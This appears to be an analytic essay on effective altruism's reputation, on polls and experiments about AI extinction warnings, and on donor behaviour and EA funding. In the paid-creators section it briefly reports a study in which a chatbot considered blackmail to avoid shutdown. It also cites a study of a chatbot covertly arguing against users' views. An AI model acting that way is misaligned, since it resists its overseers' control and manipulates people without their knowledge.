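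People outside the administration also criticized effective altruism. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". On the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thinks the movement's excesses are much worse than the alarm about AI that Trump complains of. If EA's reputation fell that autumn, it would be hard to tell whose criticism caused it.

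### How the movement responded

Anthropic was already distancing itself from effective altruism (EA) when the campaign began. Leaders of EA organisations were more welcoming of the attention. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP, in a report that eNCA republished, that people were now "curious to learn about us". He said the movement could better explain ideas that are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand, and stressed that global health gets much more money than AI. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA has no leader, but admitted that this sometimes leaves its story untold.

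Olvera noticed that much of the movement was not speaking up. This could be because avoiding the label has been a common habit since FTX. Silence is risky when so few people know the movement, because many Americans will have first heard of effective altruism from someone attacking it.

Peter Singer answered the administration more combatively in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He points to GiveWell, which has directed $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good reply to the line about shrimp. He also contrasts Trump's net approval rating of −26% with EA's majority support "among those who are familiar with its tenets", for which he cites *The Economist*.

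That comparison is unfair to Trump because nearly every American has an opinion of him, including people who can't stand him. In the 2025 Pulse survey, the few people who knew about EA tended to be young, well paid and highly educated, and some had probably sought the movement out because it appealed to them. A favorable majority among them is weak evidence of what voters in general would think if they knew as much about EA.

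### What later polls can show

No published poll seems to have measured the campaign's effect on public opinion of effective altruism. The polls from that autumn asked about AI instead. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI has grown since the campaign began. But a single poll can't show a change, and the hacking incidents and the companies' own warnings, which were in the news during the same weeks, could also explain one. The administration had evidently not won most people over on AI by October, when International Business Times published *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI* (2026). It may still have damaged the movement's reputation, since voters can fear AI and also dislike effective altruists.

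When somebody runs the poll, the result will be easy to misread. Suppose 1.5% of adults knew about EA before the campaign and 67% of them liked it, which makes supporters 1% of all adults. Another 8% of adults then learn about it from the attacks, and 30% of them like what they hear. Supporters now make up 3.4% of adults, but the share of informed people who like EA has dropped from 67% to 36%, even though nobody who already knew about it has changed their mind. Critics could correctly report that support had collapsed while members correctly reported that it had more than tripled. Pollsters could avoid some of this confusion by reporting supporters and opponents as shares of all adults, alongside the share who know what EA is.

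## Experiments on warnings of human extinction

The Trump administration attacked effective altruists partly for spreading the idea that AI might kill everybody. Some people who hear that warning might come to believe that extinction is possible but feel no more worried, because they think it is decades off. Others might be frightened but do nothing, because they can't think of anything useful to do, or might decide that the speaker is a crank. Researchers have measured belief and concern fairly often and willingness to act much less, but they have hardly studied how the warning affects trust in the speaker.

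### How worried Americans already are

Experiments that test such warnings in 2026 have an audience that is uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from late September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely to say "too quickly" (76%) than Republicans (54%), but large majorities of both wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

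Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), which is the subject of most extinction warnings. About 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A campaign for a halt therefore starts with the support of a sizeable minority, though CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that more people preferred slowing development to stopping it.

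Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before the hacking incidents and warnings of that September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February. The two pollsters offered slightly different answer options, so the one-point difference between their results is not meaningful. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened that year, most of all among young adults, after improving for two years.

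YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Warnings over those three years may have persuaded liberals but not conservatives. Liberals may instead have soured on AI because they dislike the technology executives who allied themselves with Trump.

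Rethink Priorities found less worry in its 2025 Pulse survey, in which 37% of adults worried "only a little bit" about AI's effects on their lives and on society, and 19% not at all. The difference from the Quinnipiac poll is probably due more to wording than to timing, though Pulse ran a year and a half earlier and worry had been rising since 2023. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worry, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were about something that could potentially happen. A person can call human extinction very concerning when a pollster brings it up and otherwise not think about it.

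In Pulse, about 2,800 people also rated statements about AI from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). The statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2. A statement of concern about problems such as bias and privacy averaged 1.4, but a version that put those problems ahead of more speculative harms averaged 1.0. People who agreed with one kind of warning tended to agree with the other, although advocates often treat the two concerns as rivals.

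### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They worried that fear of extinction distracts people from harms such as biased software and faked pornography. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their line to dispute it.

The argument depends on several causal claims, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each of them. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, this attracts hype and investment, and the hype draws attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have attracted the investment by itself, and the investment may then have made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase the hype, people who hear more about AI might pay more attention to its present harms.

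Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the simplest form of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about everything else. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with their opening lines, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in quality of writing.

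Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
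|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
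| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made existential harm seem somewhat more plausible. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third experiment. If anything, a frightening story about AI seems to make people slightly more suspicious of AI in general. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

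The experiments can't rule out distraction in institutions. A person can raise two ratings at once, but a legislative committee with time for one hearing on AI, or a foundation with one grant to give, has to choose one subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals but considers the question still open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics who blame the AI safety movement for where research money goes would need to compare budgets, because their claim is about institutions.

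### Longer articles and a lecture

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person affects readers' views of it. It mostly didn't among the 718 participants who read neutral articles in one style or the other. To check that reading could change anybody's mind at all, they also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks. They analysed responses from the 97 who passed a test of whether they had read it.

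The packet made these readers think worse of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for this was overwhelming. Readers also lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe, and the data were about 37 times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. The result was inconclusive for readers' views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is the core of the extinction argument. That may be because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. Readers hardly changed their minds about how much responsibility developers bear for harm.

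The study compared the same people before and after the packet, with no control group for the packet itself, and participants could probably guess what the researchers expected. It still shows that a warning's general mood can affect readers when its specific claim may not. A reader who comes to dislike AI without fearing that it will escape control might support banning AI in schools but have no view on large training runs.

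In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes discussing objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys of the audience from before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 could be matched across both surveys.

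| How much they already knew about the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone matched | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

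The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People also became more confident in their answers, and newcomers' confidence rose the most. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

Soares, the speaker, was one of the two people who reported these results, and the results cover only half of the audience. A bigger problem is that the audience chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and people repelled by the title would not have come. Before Soares spoke, the audience already put the risk at about 50%, while the median answer to a similar question among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. None of the fifteen newcomers lowered their estimate, which is weak evidence against the idea that blunt talk of extinction makes people recoil, but fifteen willing listeners don't represent the general public.

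The pattern among the experts rests on two people changing their minds, which is too few to interpret. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), provides a little more evidence. Participants read articles on AI safety, and their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. It would make sense for people who have already heard the arguments to change their views less.

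### The argument for talking about jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that even if warnings of extinction persuade people, other warnings are better at getting them to act. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who want the public to take AI risk seriously. They accept that AI might cause extinction, but complain that saying so has not produced a movement.

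Their main test involved 1,063 American adults in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

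The theme of a message mattered more than its style. For jobs and children, plain statements of the risk did better than appeals to expert consensus or to what other people think. This is useful for writing slogans, but a forced choice only ranks messages and doesn't show how far apart they are. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 11%. If respondents can sense the difference, the extinction message will lose almost every time, even though the difference would hardly matter to a campaigner. But the extinction message might instead be far less effective. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because it didn't measure actions such as signing a petition.

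Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One of the three on mental health, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's result. A better message about extinction might likewise have raised the result for that theme. The researchers' focus groups also complicate the result for jobs, because participants cared a great deal about losing work to AI but seldom saw it as a political matter, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain.

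Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings of extinction do badly because people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that they apply to AI. The idea about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people who think about dying cling harder to their existing view of the world. That theory is less secure since Many Labs 4, published in 2022, combined results from 21 laboratories that had repeated one of its classic experiments and found no effect.

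Their other evidence is that warnings of extinction had been in the news for three years without raising much interest. In their survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. People rarely searched Google for "AI extinction", but searches for "AI regulation" jumped in August 2025 after reports about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that searches reflect curiosity and fade fast. Their claim that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about extinction is also out of date, at least for American liberals.

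The last step in the argument depends on how legislators respond if voters demand protection for children. They might require companies to test systems before release and let outsiders audit them, and the same rules could later catch a system capable of much greater harm. Or they might only set an age limit for chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that both are possible. Leicht's worry that an AI safety movement would drift towards popular complaints is about the second outcome.

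### Fear and something to do about it

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly to get people to stop smoking, drive carefully or see a doctor. The best-known account is the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte set out in 1992. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial, they stop listening. If it seems serious, they consider whether anything would work against it and whether they could do it themselves. If they think so, they try to deal with the danger. Otherwise they try to deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, deciding that the danger is exaggerated or getting angry with whoever brought it up.

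A 1965 experiment at Yale shows how much the second judgement can matter. Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave students alarming material about tetanus and urged them to get a free injection at the campus health centre. Many said they intended to, but only about 3% went. Students already knew where the health centre was, but when the material also included a campus map and asked them to plan a time for their visit, about 28% went.

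In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, covering some 27,000 people. On average, messages designed to frighten people changed their attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations more than comparison messages did, a modest effect. The effect was about 0.43 when the message also told people they could do something effective and 0.21 when it didn't. Fear worked better for actions people need to take only once. The researchers looked for circumstances in which fear appeals backfired and found none.

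That last finding contradicts the strict version of Witte's model, which predicts that frightening people who have no effective response leaves them worse off than not frightening them at all. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had reported results closer to the strict version. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour, and found that threat changed behaviour only when people also had an effective response. Very few experiments met those criteria. In both analyses, threats worked best when people also had something they could do about them.

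An extinction campaign, like Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, presents a strong threat but gives people little reason to think their response will work. They have to believe that a letter or a march will influence a government and that the government can influence the companies. Almost none of the health research deals with a chain like that. The Doomsday packet's finding that readers lost confidence in safety testing, one of the main remedies that AI safety organisations propose, is therefore more important than it seemed. A warning that convinces people the usual remedies won't work needs to offer another, and a call for a pause does so, at least for people who think governments could enforce one.

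People who advise against gloomy messages often cite a 2011 experiment on climate change. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer had 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is fair, the terrible ending increased scepticism about global warming. In a second study, with 45 people, those who did a word puzzle that brought to mind the idea of a just world before they watched a frightening video became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Feinberg and Willer suggested that the deaths of innocent children in a ruined climate would make the world unjust, and that some people find it easier to reject the climate science than to stop believing the world is just.

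The idea is clever and would apply equally to AI, but samples of 97 and 45 are much too small to settle it, especially since the effect appears only in some participants. A far larger project, published in 2024, tested eleven kinds of climate message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. It didn't repeat Feinberg and Willer's design, so it neither confirms nor refutes their findings. The message meant to provoke negative emotions did the most to increase sharing of information on social media, raising the proportion of people who shared by about 12 percentage points. But none of the eleven made people work harder at a tedious task that paid for planting real trees, and several made them work less.

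### Paid creators and their audiences

Many AI safety campaigners now have to judge their work by shares and views. For years the movement's donors tried mainly to persuade elite institutions, but in 2025 and 2026 several groups began paying online video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley whose members had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. One member had previously made videos about novels. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

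ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The title of one of its collaborations, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", combines a severe threat with a very easy response.

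A view shows only that somebody started watching. Many of the 1.8 million would have watched whatever SciShow put out that week, and some will have skipped the part about extinction. A survey of viewers alone would not show whether the video changed their minds. If 70% said a week later that they worry about AI, the same share of the channel's audience might have worried beforehand, or worried people might have been more likely to click. ControlAI could measure the effect by listing twenty willing channels, sponsoring ten chosen at random and surveying all twenty audiences a month later.

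Hank Green, the SciShow star who presented the programme's case to the public, is a good example of how someone can give an idea attention without believing it. He took ControlAI's money and interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but told the newspaper that he still leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

Frightening titles do attract viewers. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one that flopped about an experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video then got 10 million views. This is one creator's account of one video, but it is as close as the campaigns come to an experiment, since only the title changed. It also illustrates a risk of choosing messages by view count, which can push each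 title to be more frightening than the last.

Experiments that pay people to read something can also overstate its effect. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The chatbot had little effect over the eight weeks, partly because people seldom raise any given political topic. In most earlier experiments, researchers had paid participants to discuss one. The headline experiments may overstate effects for a similar reason, since most people outside a survey can scroll past a story about extinction. Sponsored videos partly avoid this problem by reaching people who came to watch something else. They can also reach the same person many times, unlike a single survey, so a long campaign could have a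 larger or smaller effect than the experiments suggest.

### Alarm or restraint

The best argument for warning of extinction is that the warning may be true, which experiments on audiences cannot test. A speaker who thinks extinction is more likely than not, but talks only about jobs because jobs do better in surveys, is hiding the real reason for the campaign. Gleiberman criticised effective altruists for using bednets to hide their priorities in much the same way. Honesty also requires people who think the chance is 5% not to sound certain of doom, even if sounding certain gets more views.

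Advocates of alarm also hope to widen the range of opinions that respectable people can hold, so that a proposal such as mandatory testing looks moderate. *Effective AI Outreach* credits the Doomsday Clock, the film *Dr. Strangelove* and public protest with creating the pressure for nuclear treaties. The history is suggestive, but the Cuban missile crisis also frightened governments, and it is hard to separate its effect from theirs. Trippenbach and colleagues think the comparison with AI fails because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Simpson's team, who found that one group's radical demands had almost no effect on how people saw a moderate group. But their participants read about a radical group only once, and a change in what counts as respectable might take years.

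The most common fear among those who favor restraint is that people won't believe warnings of extinction. This is the claim that researchers have tested best, and the evidence is mostly against it. Extinction headlines made existential harm seem more plausible. Even in 2023, 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of this group, was that other problems such as climate change mattered more. Only 23% of them rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, which is roughly 6% of the public. Some of the others may have thought the idea too silly to mention, but the main obstacle seems to have been that people worried more about other problems.

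The worry that warnings of extinction cause fatalism is harder to dismiss. Some organisers find strangers receptive to the claim that AI companies are moving too fast, but expect them to lose heart if the conversation turns to everyone dying soon. The fear appeal research gives some support to this expectation, as does the readers' loss of confidence in safety testing. But none of the experiments on AI warnings followed frightened people to see whether they gave up. A survey may not distinguish someone who has despaired from someone about to join a protest, since both will report a very high chance of extinction.

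The researchers didn't ask participants how much they trusted the person or newspaper giving the warning, so the experiments can't show whether the warning reduced the source's credibility. They also didn't vary the messenger, so it is unknown whether a nurse or a general would be more effective than a programmer. In the Pulse survey, women were more worried about AI than men were, although people in AI safety sometimes worry that the men who usually deliver the warning put women off.

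An inexpensive experiment could test how extinction warnings affect trust in the speaker. Researchers could show people the same speaker putting the chance of extinction at either 10% or 95%, with or without suggesting a specific action. They could then ask participants what they believe, how they feel and whether they would trust the speaker on another subject, and count how many write to a legislator. Asking about the speaker again a year later would be the most important step, because a warning that impresses people at first may reduce their trust as years pass without a catastrophe. All experiments on extinction warnings so far have ended within a day.

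## Evidence on donors

A donation is stronger evidence of concern about AI than a poll answer because it costs the donor money and leaves a record. Donors fall into three groups. The American public gives hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but most people have never heard of effective altruism. Committed members of the movement give a share of an ordinary salary. A few very large funders supply most of the movement's money, so one funder's change of mind can matter more to an AI safety organisation than a large shift in public opinion.

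### What the public wants to fund

In 2024, 54% of American adults said they had given to charity in the past year, according to Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*. Only 2% of donors reported using a recognised charity evaluator. *Pulse* estimates that about 69% of adults would support donations to cancer research more than donations to global health.

For the 2025 wave, Rethink Priorities randomly assigned 2,773 people to rate the importance of ten causes and 2,835 to rate how far they supported or opposed donors giving to each, from −3 to +3. Cancer research came first on both questions, with 8.9 out of 10 for importance and 2.4 for donations, and mental health came second. AI risk and nuclear weapons tied for last on donations at 1.1, which is still mild support.

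Nuclear weapons are the odd case, because people rated them among the most important problems on the list (8.3). The researchers suspect that people don't know of any charity that could help. The same may be true of AI. Someone who thinks only governments can restrain AI companies has no obvious reason to donate, however worried they are.

Asking people what they support is a poor way to predict what they will give. GlobalGiving UK's *The psychology of giving following government aid cuts* compared Britons and Germans, and found that the Germans said they were less willing to give but then gave more. It also casts doubt on whether drawing attention to aid cuts brings in donations. GiveWell's donors may be an exception. Leaving out Coefficient Giving's money, the amount GiveWell moved roughly doubled to about $490 million in 2025, the year the United States cut its foreign aid. When a reader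 asked Moore whether the cuts explained this, he was unsure.

In a 2024 survey, most Americans disagreed that it was both possible and good for most people in the country to give 10% of their income to people in poor countries, which is the movement's best-known demand. The question was blunter than any real pledge. Respondents at every income level also probably underestimated how rich they are by world standards, so some may have overestimated the sacrifice they were rejecting.

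### Stories, statistics and split donations

Effective altruists ask donors to think about numbers, and a set of experiments suggests that this can reduce giving. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid people five one-dollar bills to fill in a questionnaire, then handed them an appeal from Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. People who read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans gave $1.14, and people who read both gave $1.43.

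In another of the experiments, the researchers first told some participants that people tend to give more to an identified victim than to a statistic. This narrowed the gap mainly by reducing gifts to Rokia, which fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed ($1.17 and $1.26).

There is some doubt about this well-known result. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated two of the experiments online with about 1,000 people and found that participants did not give more when the victim was identified. However, the money was imaginary, which may explain the difference.

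Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood ran an experiment with fundraising letters from the American charity Freedom from Hunger. Every letter told a story about a beneficiary, and some also described scientific evidence that the charity's programmes worked. Overall, the evidence made no difference to how many people gave or how much. Among recent donors, those who had previously made large gifts became more likely to give, while those who had made small gifts gave less. If that pattern is general, evidence appeals to the kind of donor GiveWell already has and puts off some others.

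Information seems to redirect donations more than it increases them. Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public to compare the best charities helping the global poor with the average one. They typically said the best achieve 1.5 times as much, whereas experts said about 100 times. People who learned of the gap gave more to the most effective charity and less to the average one.

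Caviola and Joshua Greene (2023) then tried to redirect money to effective charities without asking donors to abandon a cause they love. Participants named their favourite charity and read about a highly effective one that experts recommended. Some had to give the whole donation to one charity, while others could also split it between the two. The option to split raised the amount going to the effective charity by 76%.

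Letting donors split their gift between a favourite charity and an effective one doesn't obviously raise more for the effective one, because a person who would have given it everything may now give it only half. Suppose 100 people have $10 each. If they must choose one charity and 25 pick the effective one, it gets $250. If they may split, and 10 still give it everything while 68 give it half, it gets $100 + $340 = $440, which is 76% more. The gain depends on there being many people who won't abandon their favourite but don't much mind giving it less.

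Matching the donations, at a higher rate for people who gave more to the effective charity, added another 55%. Caviola and Greene built a website on these results, Giving Multiplier, which raised over $1.5 million in its first 14 months. By Moore's count, it still directs more than $1 million a year to charities. GiveWell directs several hundred times as much.

An experiment can also show an effect on attitudes without a clear effect on behaviour. Rethink Priorities' *Should farmed animal donation appeals de-emphasize diet change* found that two appeals for farm animals made donating seem somewhat more worthwhile, but neither reliably got more people to ask for further information.

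### The 10% Pledge

People who sign the 10% Pledge publicly promise to give at least a tenth of their income, until they retire, to the organisations they believe can use it best. Giving What We Can's *The 🔸10% Pledge* listed 11,153 signatories from 118 countries in August 2026. Another 1,603 people had taken a trial pledge, choosing the percentage and the number of years themselves. Twenty-two people had taken the Further Pledge, which commits them to living on a fixed allowance and giving away everything above it. Giving without limit, which critics see as the logical conclusion of effective altruism, is evidently very rare.

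The pledge isn't legally binding, and members record their own donations on an online dashboard, so the number of signatories is weak evidence of how many people keep the promise. Giving What We Can's evaluation of its work from 2020 to 2022 found that fewer people recorded donations as the years went by, but that average giving per signatory held up because those who continued gave more. For example, if ten people give $5,000 each, and later four stop and the other six give $9,000 each, the average across all ten rises to $5,400. Some people who stopped recording donations may also still be giving.

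The effect of the pledge itself is even harder to measure, because the people who sign it are already generous. If someone who gives 8% of a $60,000 salary signs and goes up to 10%, the dashboard will show $6,000 a year. The pledge caused at most $1,200 of that, and perhaps less if a pay rise would have had the same effect. Giving What We Can has asked members what they would have given otherwise, but few people can know this, and it is flattering to think one would have been generous anyway.

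There are decent reasons to think that the pledge increases donations. It is a costly signal only if people keep it, and friends who have seen the orange diamond that signatories put beside their names online may notice if they don't. Friends may also copy them, which records of the signatory's own donations would not show. A proper test would ask a random half of people who are about to sign to wait a year, then compare the two groups' tax receipts. Giving What We Can might reasonably hesitate to run such a test, because it would mean asking people to put off giving.

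Signatories are a minority even among the movement's small donors. Moore estimates that about 86,000 people gave through effective giving organisations in 2025, up from 69,000, though someone who gave through two organisations is counted twice. At almost all of these organisations, a small share of donors gives much of the money.

### Funding before and after FTX

Work on existential risk from AI has always relied on a few rich people. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute started with a handful of private donors, led by the investor Peter Thiel. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, later became the main funder. It mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna.

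FTX briefly looked like a second source of funding on the same scale. Its Future Fund opened in February 2022, said it might give away as much as $1 billion that year, and had committed about $160 million by September. After the collapse in November, some organisations never got money they had been promised, and others worried that the bankruptcy estate would demand back what they had already spent. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it decided which of the projects that had lost FTX funding to support.

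The damage to overall funding was smaller than many people remember. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco at first reported a steady decline since 2022. A reader calculated from the same spreadsheet that, after inflation, grants fell between 2022 and 2024 by 9% for global health, 13% for long-term risks and 23% for animal welfare. Other readers then pointed out funders missing from the data, and Jacco withdrew the claim of a general decline. Coefficient Giving's total stayed at about $650 million a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Moore, then rose to about $1 billion.

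FTX's failure therefore hurt particular organisations badly and ended the hope of much larger sums, but it didn't cause a lasting collapse in funding. It's unclear from the totals whether it put off smaller donors, because one big foundation's grants can make up for the loss of thousands of them.

### Whether global health still gets more than AI

When accused of being obsessed with AI, effective altruists often reply that global health gets more of their money. The table gives 2025 amounts for checking this claim. They come from multiplying Moore's rounded totals by his rounded percentages, so each could be off by tens of millions of dollars. The catastrophic risks category includes pandemics as well as AI.

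| Source of the money, 2025 | Total | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000m | $350m | $500m | $100m |
| GiveWell, without Coefficient's money | $490m | $490m | $0 | $0 |
| All other organisations | $490m | $200m | $100m | $50m |
| Everyone | $1,980m | $1,040m | $600m | $150m |

So the claim was true in 2025, but only because of GiveWell. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) covers Coefficient Giving alone and reports nearly $490 million for long-term risks and about $150 million for global health. The first figure matches Moore's, but the second is less than half of his. It also looks low beside the foundation's own statement, in *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), that it approved over $400 million for people and farm animals. If animals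 got about $100 million of that, people got at least $300 million. Jacobin may have used a narrower category that excludes some medical research grants. Either way, Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, spent more on catastrophic risks than on the world's poor.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

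In July the foundation also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expected to grant roughly $1 billion or more over the year, up from $418 million. Much of this is the same money, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. With other funders included, global health may still receive slightly more than AI in 2026, but the two are now too close to predict which will receive more. Zachary Robinson told AFP in the autumn that global health gets much more, but he was describing 2025.

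The balance of Coefficient Giving's spending between health and AI could shift towards AI in 2027. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase a one-off surge, whereas the foundation plans to keep expanding its AI work for as long as it finds projects worth funding. Spending more on health also means funding programmes that achieve less per dollar. The foundation will now fund those that save a year of healthy life for $100, up from its previous limit of about $50. It accepts that this gives donors some reason to give elsewhere, but warns them not to put too much weight on it.

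### Whether urgency raises donations

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned donors to receive an urgent or a calm appeal for existential risk work and compared how much they gave. The remaining evidence comes from giving records, which are suggestive but easy to overinterpret.

Coefficient Giving's AI grants multiplied as warnings about AI grew louder. The head of that programme cites urgency, particularly a growing belief that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, but the reasons given for this belief are rapid progress in AI, AI companies' revenue and everyday use of the systems, rather than rhetoric. The foundation also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be big enough to use their money. Its giving to GiveWell, which is not promoted with warnings of extinction, grew just as dramatically at the same time. Expected wealth explains both increases,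 whereas alarm would mainly explain the growth in AI grants.

Beliefs about AI have also influenced Coefficient Giving's malaria budget. It reasons that if transformative AI goes well, the world will be so much richer that poor countries will need less charity, so money for global health does more good now than later. It lists this as a secondary reason for the surge in global health funding.

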